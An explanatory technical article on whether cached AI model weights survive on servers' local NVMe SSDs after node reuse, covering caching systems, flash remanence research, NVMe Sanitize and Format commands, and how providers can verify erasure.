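# Do model weights survive on a server's local SSD after the server is reused?

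## How do model weights end up on a server's local SSD, and who gets the server next?

Model weights are the learned numbers in a trained AI model. Running the model consists mostly of multiplying its inputs by these numbers, so anyone who copies the weights can run the model without having paid to train it. A company that offers a model to users keeps a master copy in remote storage. The servers that answer users often hold copies on their own solid-state drives (SSDs) too, because loading a file from a local drive is far faster than fetching it over a network.

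Companies rent many of those servers by the hour from cloud providers, which pass them from one customer to the next, replace faulty parts and eventually sell or scrap the hardware. Someone who later uses or acquires the hardware might still be able to read a copy of the weights. Whether they could depends partly on how flash memory handles deletion and partly on who is trying to read them.

A node is one physical server in a cluster. Here, it has AI accelerators (usually GPUs) and its own SSDs, which it accesses through NVMe, the command interface of modern drives. A local weight cache is a copy of the weights stored on a node's own NVMe drives to make loading faster. Node reuse means any change after which another workload, customer or organization controls the node or its drives. This includes a colleague's job starting on the same machine the next day and a stranger buying the drive five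 years later.

### The size of a copy

The size of a set of weights is roughly the number of parameters (each parameter is one learned number) times the bytes that each one takes up. Kimi K3 is a very large open-weight model, meaning that its developer lets anyone download the weights. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives 2.8 trillion parameters, with weights in MXFP4, a format that spends about four bits on each. Four bits are half a byte, so:

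2.8 × 10¹² parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes (TB)

The same weights would fill 5.6 TB at 16 bits per parameter, a common choice for unquantized models. The real files are slightly larger than the four-bit estimate because MXFP4 adds a scale factor for each block of numbers and some other parts of the model take more space. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out GPU servers, gives the measured total as 1,560.94 gigabytes (GB) in 96 files, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. The model's successor has the same number of parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. The smaller model described in Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026) would fill 0.5 TB at four bits per parameter and 2 TB at 16.

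A leftover copy of any of these models harms nobody, because the developers give the weights away. These models are useful here for comparison with those whose leftover copies would matter: closed models, whose owners keep the weights and often the size secret, and open models that a company has trained further on private data.

### Why servers keep copies

A server that must download hundreds of gigabytes of model weights before answering its first request sits idle in the meantime, which is expensive. *Reduce inference cold starts on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod with model caching*, an announcement from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, says that downloading a 145 GB model takes 20 minutes or more, and that DeepSeek-R1, at over 600 GB, takes more than 30. When traffic jumps and the system starts five more copies of the model, each copy repeats the download. AWS expects a cache on local NVMe drives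 to deliver about 7 GB per second, fast enough for a node to read all of Kimi K3 in under four minutes. In AWS's benchmarks, on models of 57 to 145 GB, adding capacity was around 60 percent faster with the cache.

AWS's *Accelerate model loading on Amazon EKS* gives a higher figure for local drives, about 30 GB per second, compared with about 1 GB per second for the network-attached disk the server boots from. The 30 GB figure probably counts several drives working together, since the same guide describes joining them into a RAID 0 array, which splits files across the drives.

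Running a very large model can put a full copy of its weights on each of several servers. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on four nodes with eight GPUs each. The software splits the model across the 32 GPUs as it loads, but each GPU reads its slices from the local disk, so every node first needs the complete set of files. After about 32 minutes of downloading, one deployment had put four full copies on local drives, 6.24 TB in all. The nodes were spot machines, which a provider rents out cheaply from surplus capacity and may take back when it needs them.

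A shortage of space doesn't quickly force out old copies either. The largest machine in AWS's list of suitable types has 30,000 GB of local NVMe storage, enough for 19 copies of Kimi K3.

### Two caching systems

Amazon SageMaker HyperPod is AWS's managed service for clusters of AI servers. Its caching feature runs on Kubernetes, open-source software that decides which node runs which program. Kubernetes runs programs in pods, which are groups of one or more containers (packaged programs) that run together on one node. HyperPod caches weights in a hostPath, a directory of the node itself that Kubernetes makes available inside the pod. Files in a hostPath remain after the pod is deleted, unlike those in an emptyDir, a scratch directory on disk or in memory that Kubernetes creates for a pod and deletes with it.

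The cache is off by default. AWS's *Model weights caching and image caching* describes what happens when a customer turns it on for a deployment. A controller program called an operator downloads the weights from remote storage to the NVMe drives of every eligible node, in a separate directory for each deployment (under /opt/dlami/nvme by default). When a node has the full set, the operator labels the node to mark its cache as warm. Kubernetes then favours warm nodes when it places new pods, and pods on those nodes mount the directory read-only and load the model from it. A pod placed on another node can still load the weights from the remote source.

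If a pod restarts, the files remain and the next pod on that node uses them. If the customer points the deployment at new weights, the operator builds a second cache, switches to it and cleans up the first. When the customer deletes the deployment, the operator removes the cached files from the nodes it populated, and the storage is "freed for other workloads", according to the launch announcement.

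Both AWS documents describe this last step as removing files, and neither mentions overwriting the data or sending the drive an erase command. The operator can clean only the nodes it can still reach. After a node fails and AWS replaces it, the operator fills the cache on the new node but cannot delete the old copy, which left with the failed node.

AWS's *Deploy models from local NVMe storage using kubectl* describes a manual method. The customer starts a one-off pod that copies the weights to a node's NVMe drive, then deletes the pod. The files stay on the drive by design, and the guide includes no step for removing them later. In another variant, a start-up script copies the weights from the NVMe drive into an emptyDir held in memory. Removing the pod deletes the copy in memory but leaves the one on the SSD.

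KServe, an open-source system for serving models on Kubernetes, achieves much the same result with a different design. An administrator defines a group of nodes and a local path, then creates a LocalModelCache resource that specifies a model and the group. KServe starts a download job on each node and puts the files in a local persistent volume. Kubernetes tracks this part of the node's storage separately from any pod, and several pods can share it. The example in KServe's documentation sets aside 1.7 TB per volume on servers with NVIDIA A100 GPUs. This cache, too, is off by default.

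Customers can also load weights without caching them on the SSD. AWS's guide to model loading covers Run:ai Model Streamer, which reads weights from remote storage into GPU memory, so the SSD need not hold them. To that extent, the customer chooses whether the SSD holds any weights that could be left behind, and caches them there for speed.

### What ends a copy's use

Seven kinds of event can end the use of a cached copy. In the table, a tenant is a customer who runs workloads on a provider's machines, and an instance is the virtual or physical server that the tenant rents.

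| Event | What happens to the cached files | Who could hold the storage next |
|---|---|---|
| The customer deletes the pod | Kubernetes deletes an emptyDir; files in a hostPath stay | Other pods on the node, usually the same customer's |
| The node reboots | Files on the SSD stay; copies in memory vanish | The same customer |
| The customer stops or terminates the instance, or the provider reclaims it | The customer loses access to the local drives | The provider |
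| The provider gives the node to another tenant | The outcome depends on what the provider did in between | The new tenant |
| A technician swaps a faulty drive | The drive leaves with whatever is on it | The provider's staff, a repair firm or the manufacturer |
| A company returns a leased server | Anything that the company has not erased goes too | The leasing firm, then a reseller or the next lessee |
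| The owner retires the drive | The outcome depends on erasure or destruction | A recycler or a second-hand buyer; nobody, if a shredder gets it first |

The first event can expose one deployment's caches to another, even though the hardware stays where it is. The one-off pod in AWS's manual method mounts the whole of /opt/dlami/nvme, the directory where HyperPod keeps its caches by default. Another pod with that mount and sufficient permissions could read the caches of every deployment on the node. Separate directories keep deployments from interfering with each other, but they don't block a pod that mounts the parent directory. An administrator can prevent this by forbidding such mounts. The exposure hardly matters for a single team, but it matters a good deal to a company that runs several clients' models on one cluster.

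A customer who reboots an instance normally returns to the same machine and can still delete data from it. If the customer stops the instance instead, the provider may start it again on different hardware, and the customer cannot clean the old drives. The weights' owner then relies on the provider, and large providers promise that the next tenant will not see the old data.

After any of the last three events, the drive may leave the data centre, and its next holder may have no contract with the owner of the weights. Faulty drives are especially difficult to handle because a drive can stop responding to commands, including erase commands, while its flash chips remain intact. If the node used RAID 0, a single drive holds only slices of the larger files, so it is less useful to whoever finds it, but still of some use.

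### Deleted, out of reach or gone

Data remanence is data that can still be recovered after someone has tried to delete it or has given up the storage. Discussions of it often treat three different things as one.

Deleting a file removes its name from the file system's records and frees its space for new files, but the contents may still be on the drive. AWS's description of HyperPod's clean-up establishes only that files are deleted in this sense.

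Losing access means that someone can no longer reach the storage, whatever is on it. AWS warns that data on local NVMe drives "is lost when a node is replaced", for instance after a hardware failure or when the provider reclaims a spot machine. A customer who wants to keep serving a model can no longer load the weights from the old drive, so the new node must download them again. The flash chips in the old drive may still hold the weights, because the warning covers only what the customer can reach.

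Calling data unrecoverable means that nobody can recover it, so the claim must state the method used and how much recovery effort that method can withstand. If a drive holds only encrypted weights and every copy of the key is gone, the data is still physically present, but nobody can turn it back into a model without breaking the encryption. This is a stronger claim than saying the weights are no longer visible.

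### Three possible readers

The later tenant, who rents the node next and uses normal commands, is the most ordinary of the possible readers. This tenant can list the files and, with administrator rights, can also bypass the file system and read the whole drive address by address. That would reveal a deleted cache if the drive still returned the old contents. A tenant who rents the whole physical server (known as bare metal) may also be able to send the drive administrative commands. All of these requests pass through the drive's firmware, so the tenant gets only what the firmware returns. A tenant who did find an old cache could read all of Kimi K3 in less than four minutes at 7 GB per second, although sending it out over the network would take longer.

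Wiping a drive between tenants protects one tenant from the next but does little against an insider at the provider. An employee, or an intruder with an employee's credentials, might copy the drive before the wipe, skip the wipe and record it as done, carry the drive out of the building, or obtain the encryption keys.

The third reader has the drive in a laboratory, perhaps after buying it second-hand or receiving it from an insider. With the right equipment, a specialist can remove the flash chips and read them directly, bypassing the firmware. This is slow, and the specialist must then piece the files together from scattered fragments. It can be worth attempting because an SSD writes new data to a fresh location instead of over the old data, so stale copies may persist where ordinary read commands can't reach them.

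## Why does an SSD keep data that was deleted or overwritten?

An SSD cannot write new data directly over old data in its flash memory. It must erase the old data first, and each erase covers far more data than a single write. Erasing is also slow and gradually wears the memory out. SSDs therefore write new data somewhere else and erase the old data later, when they need the space. Deleted weights can survive until then, and parts of them can remain even after a full overwrite of the drive.

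### Pages, blocks and the map between them

A flash cell stores data as electric charge. Writing adds charge to selected cells, which in the simplest kind of flash changes them from 1 to 0. Erasing removes the charge and sets every cell back to 1. A drive reads and writes one page at a time, but it erases a whole block of pages at once because it applies the erasing voltage to the silicon beneath the entire block. *Evanesco* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2020) models flash with 16-kibibyte pages and 576 pages per block, so one erase clears about 9.4 megabytes. A 700 GB weight cache would fill about 43 million of these pages, or about 74,000 blocks.

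The server reads and writes data at numbered addresses. The flash translation layer, which is part of the SSD's firmware, maps each address to the page that currently holds its data. Suppose address 0 points to page 10 and the server writes new contents to address 0. The firmware puts the new contents in an empty page, say page 13, points address 0 there and marks page 10 as invalid. Page 10 still holds the old contents, but no address points to it any more.

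A drive could erase old data immediately, but it would first have to copy every valid page out of the block that holds the data. Kim and colleagues emulated such a drive, and it completed less than 4 percent as many operations per second as an ordinary one. The frequent erasing would also wear the drive out sooner, since flash that stores three bits per cell withstands only about 1,000 erase cycles, according to their paper.

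### How old copies build up

Garbage collection turns invalid pages back into free space. When erased blocks run short, the firmware chooses a block with many invalid pages, copies its valid pages to another block and then erases the first block. Until that erase, the drive holds two copies of the valid data.

That interval can be long. Modern flash stacks its cells in layers (3D NAND), and a block of these cells holds data more reliably if the drive erases it just before writing to it. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the longest wait between erasing and writing raised the error rate by 30 percent. It therefore makes sense for firmware to delay erasing old data until just before reusing the block.

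Wear leveling spreads writes across the flash so that no part wears out early. A customer writes a weight cache once and then only reads it, so its blocks wear less than the others. The firmware may move the cache to free those blocks for data that changes more often, and the original copy remains until they are erased. *Can You Recover Data After TRIM*, a guide from the data-recovery firm Rossmann Group, describes controllers that also move data to a healthier block when the current one starts to show too many bit errors.

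So a cache can leave stale copies before anyone deletes it. Kim and colleagues counted such copies in an emulated 16-gibibyte store under several workloads. A weight cache behaves like the files that a workload wrote and never changed. For those files, the peak number of stale pages averaged about a quarter of the peak number of live pages under the phone and mail-server workloads. In the worst case, the stale peak was 1.5 times the live peak. For constantly updated database files, the ratio reached 7.8. The store was small and the emulator kept it busy, so a large drive that mostly serves reads would probably accumulate fewer stale pages.

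When a block wears out, the firmware retires it and uses a reserve block instead, but the data in the old block stays intact, as Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues point out in *Investigation of Data Deletion Vulnerabilities in NAND Flash Memory Based Storage* (2020). Overwriting cannot erase that data because no address maps to a retired block.

This copying requires spare space. Drives get it from over-provisioning, which is flash capacity that the server cannot address and that the drive uses for endurance and speed. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of flash and 900 GB of usable space. They warn that user data may be on all 1,024 GB. A block that holds current data may later become spare with the same data still in it, because the spare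 capacity is not a separate region of the drive.

### One cached file, from writing to erasure

While the 700 GB cache is in use on a drive that does not encrypt its contents, the file system lists the cache's files and the drive's map points to the pages that store them.

Deleting the files may not change anything in the drive. If it doesn't, the drive still maps each address to the old page, so anyone who can bypass the file system can still read the weights.

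The next step is for the operating system to tell the drive which addresses no longer hold needed data, using the NVMe command Deallocate. The equivalent on older SATA drives is TRIM, and people often use that name for both. The operating system may send the command when it deletes a file or later; many Linux systems send it in a weekly batch. If a customer deletes a cache and gives up the node an hour later, the operating system may therefore never have sent the command.

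When the drive receives a Deallocate command, the firmware normally removes the addresses from its map and marks the pages as invalid. The drive then usually returns zeros for those addresses, though this depends on the standard and the model. *In Search of Lost Data* (Schneider, Lautner et al., 2025) describes the rules for eMMC, a type of flash storage common in phones. After a Trim command, an eMMC device must return only zeros or only ones for the addresses. After a similar command called Discard, it may still return some or all of the original data. The controller determines when to erase the flash after either command, and after Discard it may never erase it.

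A 700 GB file completely fills most of the blocks it occupies, so once it is gone, garbage collection can erase those blocks without first copying any data elsewhere. Even so, the drive may not erase them until new writes need the space. On an idle node, the weights can stay in the flash for as long as little new data is written.

The table sets out what each of the three readers from the previous section could get at each stage.

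| Stage | A later tenant, through normal commands | An insider at the provider | A laboratory with the drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files written | The complete files, if the node changed hands now | The complete files | The complete files, plus any stale copies |
| Files deleted, no Deallocate | No file names, but the contents until new data replaces them | The same | The same, plus any stale copies |
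| Deallocate processed | Usually zeros | Usually zeros through the drive's interface; more by taking the drive to a laboratory | Nearly all the contents, in scattered pages |
| Garbage collection under way | Usually zeros | The same as before | The blocks that the drive has not yet erased |
| Blocks erased | Nothing from those blocks | Nothing through the interface | Faint electrical traces, plus any copies in other blocks |

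A drive needs power and working firmware to complete the last two stages. Rossmann Group's *TRIM Data Recovery* lists cases in which deallocated data survives, including a power cut before the drive has erased the blocks and a controller failure that stops garbage collection. The firm sells recovery services and has a reason to emphasize such cases, but they follow from how the drives work. A server that fails suddenly may leave deallocated data on its drives in the same way.

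### What a full overwrite can miss

Overwriting every address removes the old weights from everything that a later tenant can read. It can still miss data in the spare flash. Suppose that the drive has 3.84 TB of addressable space, with another 10 percent as spare:

3.84 TB × 0.10 = 0.384 TB = 384 GB

The new data takes up 3.84 TB of flash. The other 384 GB could in principle be full of old weights, which would be 55 percent of the cache.

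The true amount is probably much lower. The drive keeps part of its spare flash erased and ready for writing, and it uses another part for its own tables. Old weights also share the remaining space with whatever else was on the drive. If the drive was full before the overwrite and the surviving data was a random sample of its contents, the cache's share would be 700/3,840 of 384 GB, or 70 GB. Some of the surviving pages may also be duplicates. Any further writing forces the drive to reuse more old blocks, and a second full overwrite should replace most of what the first one missed, except in retired blocks.

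The limit of 384 GB assumes that the drive has 10 percent more flash than its advertised capacity, and that new data occupies as much flash as it does address space. *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (Wei, Grupp and colleagues, 2011) examined drives with between 6 and 25 percent more flash than advertised. On a 3.84 TB drive that would be 230 to 960 GB, and the upper figure is more than the whole cache. The second assumption can fail because some drives compress what they store, so a long run of zeros may take up very little flash and leave more of the old data in place. Wei and colleagues suggest overwriting with random data for this reason.

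### The experiment of 2011

Wei and colleagues measured what data remained on an SSD's flash chips after erasure. They filled SSDs with an 88-byte pattern, called a fingerprint, repeated five times in each 512-byte sector. Each fingerprint contained a sequence number, a checksum and an identifier for the file or overwriting pass it belonged to. After applying an erasure method, the researchers took the drive apart, read the chips directly instead of relying on what the drive reported, and counted the surviving fingerprints. Their chip reader cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler one would cost as little as $200.

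In a first test, the researchers wrote 1,000 small files to an SSD and then searched its chips. They found up to 16 stale copies of some files.

They then overwrote whole drives of the eight models that did not encrypt their data, up to twenty times each. Two passes were usually enough to erase the data, but one drive still held about 1 percent of its data, or 1 GB, after twenty. On another drive, a commercial program that followed a four-pass US military standard left a single fingerprint behind, but only when the researchers had first filled the drive in random order. They could not test every combination because each test destroyed a drive, and on some models one pass in random order took more than two days.

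Erasing single files was much less effective. The researchers tried 13 published protocols and some commercial software, most of which overwrite a file several times and then delete it. On the SATA SSDs, the worst run of each method left between 4 and 76 percent of the file in the flash. These figures are minimums because the researchers tested several methods on the same drive, and a later one may have overwritten what an earlier one left. After deleting small files from an SSD and overwriting its free space 100 times, they still recovered between 79 and 87 percent of the data. A tenant who uses one of these tools to erase a cached weight file may leave much of it on the chips.

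The last set of tests covered the erase commands built into the drives. Eight of the 12 drives reported that they supported the standard ATA commands for erasing a whole drive. One of the eight encrypted its data, so the researchers couldn't check the result. Four of the other seven erased everything reliably. Two had a bug that made the command erase only the first address unless the firmware had recently restarted, though they did report the failure. The remaining drive reported success but had erased nothing. Its file system was still intact, so the next user could have mounted it and read the data without special equipment.

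### Tests since then

Later tests with ordinary recovery tools found fairly consistently that recovery depends on whether the drive received TRIM commands. *Empirical analysis of solid state disk data retention* (2011) tested 16 SSDs. Nearly all the data was recoverable without TRIM, but only up to 27 percent of blocks were recoverable with it, depending on the controller's manufacturer. *SSD Forensic* (2023), which combines a review with new tests, concludes that recovery is almost impossible once TRIM is on. It notes that data can still be recovered for a short time after deletion, because operating systems can send TRIM commands in batches. Garg and colleagues recovered all the data they had deleted from USB sticks with the normal Windows and Linux delete commands.

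File size also seems to matter. Varghese's *A Study on the Impact of TRIM and Garbage Collection* tested five SSDs at different levels of fullness and found that large files were more prone to permanent loss than small ones. This is probably because deleting a large file leaves whole blocks with no data that the drive must copy before erasing them. Cached weights are very large files, so they should be less likely than small files to survive deletion.

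These results mostly concern what the next tenant could read, and Deallocate is quite effective at keeping old data from that tenant. They do not show that the flash is empty, because a drive can return zeros for an address while the old page still holds the weights. Wei and colleagues even said that TRIM has no reliable effect on data security.

Flash chips sometimes carry old data into new products. Schneider and colleagues examined 614 cheap USB drives sold as new, most of which they ordered in 2018, and recovered someone else's data from 75 of them. They attribute this to manufacturers reusing memory chips from discarded devices. Promotional USB sticks are very different from data-centre drives, but the study shows that someone else can end up able to read a chip's data after its original device is discarded.

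The general mechanism described in the 2011 paper also applies to the NVMe drives in AI servers. Translation layers, garbage collection and spare capacity exist because of the way flash works, and NVMe changes only how the server communicates with the drive. I would not apply the paper's percentages to these drives, since both flash and firmware have changed a great deal. The failure rate of the erase commands is the least applicable, because NVMe has its own erase commands. Still, the drive labeled Drive B in the paper falsely reported a successful erase, which is a good reason not to rely on a drive's own report.

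There is less direct evidence for NVMe drives. Wei and colleagues tested ATA and USB drives, and Kim and colleagues combined an emulator with tests on bare chips, so neither study measured what a data-centre NVMe drive retains after Deallocate. Reading the chips of a modern drive is harder than it was in 2011, because many drives encrypt their contents and flash normally stores data in scrambled form to reduce errors. But scrambling alone offers little protection. *Descrambling the Scrambler* (2026) extracted the scrambling keys from commercial chips and found that chips with the same part number share the same keys, so one sample chip is enough to unscramble the others.

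Researchers have also looked for a way to remove a single file from the flash. Wei and colleagues proposed scrubbing, in which the firmware changes the remaining 1s in a stale page to 0s without erasing the block. The method has two weaknesses:

- Hasan and Ray (2020), in *Data Recovery from “Scrubbed” NAND Flash Storage*, recovered data from scrubbed pages by way of leftover electrical traces.
- Buddhanoy, Milenkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Page-Overwrite Data Sanitization in 3D NAND Flash*, found that overwriting a page damages its neighbours. In 3D flash with three bits per cell, the median error rate in neighbouring pages rose to about 5 or 13 percent, depending on the type of cell. Error correction copes with roughly 1 percent.

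Buddhanoy and colleagues propose a gentler overwrite that removes more than 90 percent of the target data and keeps the median error rate below 0.8 percent on unworn blocks. Kim and colleagues propose that the chip block access to stale pages until it erases them. With this method, their emulated drive ran at 94.5 percent of its normal speed.

### Traces in erased cells

An erased cell can keep a faint trace of its old data. In *Security Vulnerabilities in 3D NAND Flash Memory*, Buddhanoy (2026) wrote an image to commercial flash chips and heated them to imitate months of storage, then erased the block holding the image, filled it with zeros, heated the chip again and read it with a shifted voltage threshold. Cells that had originally held a 1 lost their new charge faster than those that had held a 0, which made the old image partly readable.

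Between about 62 and 80 percent of the bits were recovered correctly, depending on the chip and its treatment, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. That is enough to recognize a photograph but much less useful for model weights. Even at 80 percent, if errors fall at random, only 41 percent of four-bit numbers would be entirely correct (0.8⁴), with nothing to mark the wrong ones. The erase tests also used unencrypted data in cells holding one or two bits, whereas large drives commonly store three or more bits per cell.

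The traces grow stronger the longer data stays in the same place, which favours the attacker because a weight cache may stay put for months. An attacker could in theory also examine the cells under an electron microscope, but Kim and colleagues consider this very difficult with modern 3D flash and know of no successful demonstration. Stale pages that the drive has not yet erased are a much better source, because a laboratory can read them with few errors.

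## Which commands erase a whole NVMe drive, and how can anyone check?

Two NVMe commands, Format NVM and Sanitize, can erase a whole drive, including old data in the spare flash that an overwrite from the server can't reach. Whoever controls the physical drive can easily send these commands, but confirming that they worked is much harder because nearly all the evidence comes from the drive itself.

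### Format NVM and Sanitize

NVM Express (2024), the industry body that maintains the interface, defines both commands in its base specification. Format NVM prepares a namespace for new data. A namespace is a part of the drive's capacity that the server sees as a separate disk, and many drives have only one. The command performs a secure erase only if the sender chooses one of two settings:

- User Data Erase removes all user data. If the drive encrypts that data, it may delete the key instead.
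- Cryptographic Erase deletes the key.

If the operator uses neither setting, the drive must stop returning the old data but may leave it in the flash. The next tenant then cannot read the weights, but a laboratory might recover them from the flash chips.

Sanitize exists only to erase, and it has three actions:

- Block Erase applies the flash's own erase operation everywhere that user data may be.
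- Overwrite writes a fixed pattern to all of those places, between one and 16 times.
- Crypto Erase changes the media encryption keys, which encrypt the data on the flash itself.

| | Format NVM with secure erase | Sanitize |
|---|---|---|
| Namespaces covered | One or all, depending on the command and the drive | All |
| Spare flash and caches | All affected user data, "regardless of location" | Every location that can hold user data |
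| After a power loss | The command's definition contains no rule | The erase continues, and nobody can cancel it |
| Sign of completion | The drive's reply to the command | A status log; the reply means only that the erase has begun |
| Possible obstacles | A write-protected namespace, a security lock, or reads and writes in progress | A write-protected namespace, an enabled persistent memory region (drive memory that the server can use directly), or a firmware update awaiting a restart |

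When an operator uses Format NVM to securely erase one namespace, some drives erase only that namespace and others erase every namespace. The operator can check which will happen in the feature description that the drive provides. If the power fails during a Format, the operator should run it again, because the command's definition doesn't guarantee that the drive will finish.

Sanitize guarantees that if an insider unplugs a drive partway through, the erase resumes when the drive next has power. This doesn't help if a laboratory removes the flash chips without switching the drive back on.

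While Sanitize runs, the drive rejects ordinary reads and writes. If the sender chose restricted mode and the operation fails, the drive stays locked until another sanitize succeeds. In unrestricted mode, the operator can send an Exit Failure Mode command after a failure and put the drive back into use without having erased it. A provider that wants every failed wipe to keep a drive out of service should therefore use restricted mode.

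The drive replies to a Sanitize command as soon as the erase starts, so a script that treats this reply as completion may record a successful wipe that later fails. The Sanitize Status log shows the result. *NVMe Sanitize*, a short guide on a personal website, shows a block erase on a 500 GB drive. Partway through, the progress counter read 16,704 out of about 65,536, or 25 percent. At the end, the status value showed that the erase had succeeded and that nobody had written user data since. Just before handing over the node, a provider could usefully check that the log still shows no user data written since the erase.

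Some drives lack some or all of these options. A drive that supports Sanitize has to support only one of the three actions, and the drive in the guide supported only Block Erase. A post in the forum thread *List of NVMe Drives' Format/Sanitize Support* shows a Corsair consumer SSD that supports Format NVM but none of the Sanitize actions.

Even a successful sanitize may leave some data in the flash. The NVM Express base specification allows the drive to leave some user data unaltered if it makes that data permanently inaccessible through every interface. This rule could cover a worn-out block that no longer erases properly. Neither a later tenant nor an insider using the drive's commands could read the block, but a laboratory might. Some manufacturers try to erase such blocks too. *Erasing an SSD is Easy and Fast!* (Tanguy, 2016), a presentation from the drive maker Micron, lists bad blocks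 among those that Block Erase covers on Micron's SATA and SAS drives.

### Why tenants in virtual machines usually can't send them

A provider often divides one physical server among several tenants, each in a virtual machine. The hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, may give each one an emulated drive. The tenant's commands then go to the hypervisor, and a request to sanitize the emulated drive might not reach the real one.

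Some drives can give virtual machines direct access. They have a primary controller, which the provider uses to manage the drive, and secondary controllers for the tenants. NVM Express recommends that only primary controllers accept commands that can affect the rest of the drive, including Format NVM and Sanitize. Otherwise, one tenant could erase everyone else's data.

This is a recommendation, so a provider could configure its drives differently. Usually, a tenant can delete files, overwrite them and perhaps send Deallocate, but only the provider can erase the physical drive. Someone who rents a bare-metal server may have the primary controller and be able to send both commands. If the drive has a lockdown feature, the provider can still prevent this by setting the drive to reject those commands.

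Until recently, Sanitize also didn't suit providers' own needs on shared drives, because it always erased the whole drive. *Storage Sanitization* (Suhler, 2024) explains that when one virtual machine leaves, the provider must sanitize its namespace while the other virtual machines keep reading and writing. Suhler is an engineer at the drive maker Kioxia and chairs a storage security working group at the standards body IEEE. In August 2025, NVM Express (2025) announced a solution, a cryptographic erase for a single namespace. Changing a key works even when a physical block of flash holds data from several namespaces, whereas erasing that block would destroy the other namespaces' data too.

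### What the wipe costs in time

Suppose that a provider overwrites a 3.84 TB drive once, and that the drive can sustain writes of 2 GB per second:

3.84 × 10¹² bytes ÷ (2 × 10⁹ bytes per second) = 1,920 seconds, or 32 minutes

Sixteen passes would take about eight and a half hours. An operator can request them by accident, because a pass count of zero in the Sanitize command means 16.

The other methods are much faster because they don't send new data to every page. Tanguy reports that sanitizing a 1 TB drive takes about two seconds or about one minute, presumably for a key change and a block erase respectively. SNIA, a storage industry association, says that block-erasing an entire SSD takes seconds to minutes. If the time grew in proportion to capacity, a block erase of a 3.84 TB drive would take about four minutes, but it may take less because a larger drive can have more chips erasing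 at once.

A provider can't rent out a node while its drives are being wiped. The table assumes that 1,000 nodes change hands every day and that each node wipes all its drives in parallel. The last column converts the lost hours into the number of nodes that would be idle at any moment.

| Method | Time per node | Nodes idle on average |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite, 16 passes | 8.5 hours | 356 |
| Overwrite, one pass | 32 minutes | 22 |
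| Block erase | 4 minutes | 3 |
| Key change | 2 seconds | Fewer than 1 |

A provider with expensive AI servers thus has a strong reason to avoid overwriting. The choice between a block erase and a key change matters less, because a few minutes of erasing may add little to the total time if the provider also restarts and tests each node between customers.

Overwriting also wears out the flash. Kim and colleagues give a rated life of about 1,000 erase cycles, which a 16-pass overwrite at every handover would use up in about 63 handovers. The NVM Express base specification warns that repeated overwrites may shorten the life of flash.

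The Sanitize Status log can include the drive's own estimate, in seconds, of how long each action will take, so providers need not rely on general figures. The Overwrite estimate is for 16 passes, so a single pass should take about one-sixteenth as long.

### What a drive full of zeros proves

The 2025 revision of NIST's sanitization guidelines distinguishes verification from validation. As Connolly explains in *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, a summary for the erasure-software company Blancco, verification confirms that the sanitization operation completed successfully, while validation confirms that it effectively sanitized the data. Reading "succeeded" in the Sanitize Status log is verification, but validation requires evidence about the data itself.

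Reading only zeros from a drive after a sanitize does not prove that the flash is empty. *NVMe Sanitize* reports finding only zeros after the block erase, but the drive would probably have returned zeros either way. Drives normally deallocate every address after a sanitize. Under a companion specification from NVM Express (2024), which covers ordinary reads and writes, a deallocated address returns all zeros or all ones unless the server has asked for an error instead, and the value stays the same until someone writes there.

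Reading the drive back is still worthwhile because it can reveal a failed wipe. Wei and colleagues found a drive that falsely reported success, and reading almost any part of it would have exposed the error. A clean result also shows that a later tenant won't get the old data through ordinary read commands.

The error setting helps a little more because, when the server turns it on, the drive must return an error for a deallocated address. The person checking can then tell which zeros come from the drive's map rather than the flash.

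Sanitize has an option that asks the drive not to deallocate the addresses, so that later reads go to the flash. Those reads often fail because a block erase or key change also disrupts the error-correction data stored with each page, and the drive may return an error instead of the contents. Some drives avoid these errors by writing new data to every address after the erase, but according to the NVM Express base specification, this also destroys the evidence of whether the erase worked.

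Self-encrypting drives pose a further problem because they encrypt everything they store and decrypt it on reading. After a key change, the old encrypted weights may still be in the flash, and the drive would try to decrypt them with the new key. This produces noise or an error, so the NVM Express rules specify no particular value for reads after a Crypto Erase. Noise shows that the drive is no longer using the old key, but not that every copy of that key is gone. Removing the chips and reading them directly can't confirm this either, because encrypted data looks random both before and after the key change.

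### How many addresses to read

Reading all of a 3.84 TB drive at 6 GB per second takes about 11 minutes, longer than the block erase. A random sample is quicker. If a fraction *f* of the addresses still returns old data, the chance that *n* randomly chosen reads will find some of it is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

A complete 700 GB weight cache fills 18 percent of the drive, so 20 random reads would have a 98 percent chance of finding it. If only 384 MB survived, or 0.01 percent of the drive, 30,000 reads would give a 95 percent chance of finding any of it. A fast drive can do that many small reads in seconds.

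The person checking must also be able to recognize old data. This is hard because weights look much like noise, especially in compact formats, and so do the contents of a drive after a key change. One solution is to read the same sample before the wipe and compare the two results. A provider that doesn't want to keep a customer's data can store only a hash of each piece, a short fingerprint that changes if the data does.

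The addresses must be random because surviving data may be clustered in one region. Checking only the first and last gigabyte could easily miss a cache in the middle. Even a random sample cannot include spare flash or retired blocks.

### Looking at the flash after a sanitize

NVM Express (2024) announced a feature in August 2024 that addresses part of the problem, called post-sanitize media verification. Despite its name, it is closer to what NIST calls validation. The steps are as follows:

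1. The operator starts a sanitize and asks the drive to enter the Media Verification state if the erase succeeds.
2. In that state, the drive answers read commands with what it finds in the flash, even if the error-correction data doesn't match.
3. The operator reads as many addresses as necessary, then tells the drive to leave the state.
4. The drive deallocates all the flash that it had assigned to user data and returns to normal use.

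This removes two obstacles, the artificial zeros and the failed reads. The Linux tool for managing NVMe drives already has options for entering and leaving the state, as Arch Linux's *nvme sanitize* manual page shows. ManKier's *nvme_sanitize_log_page* (2026) lists a new field in the status log for how long the final deallocation will take.

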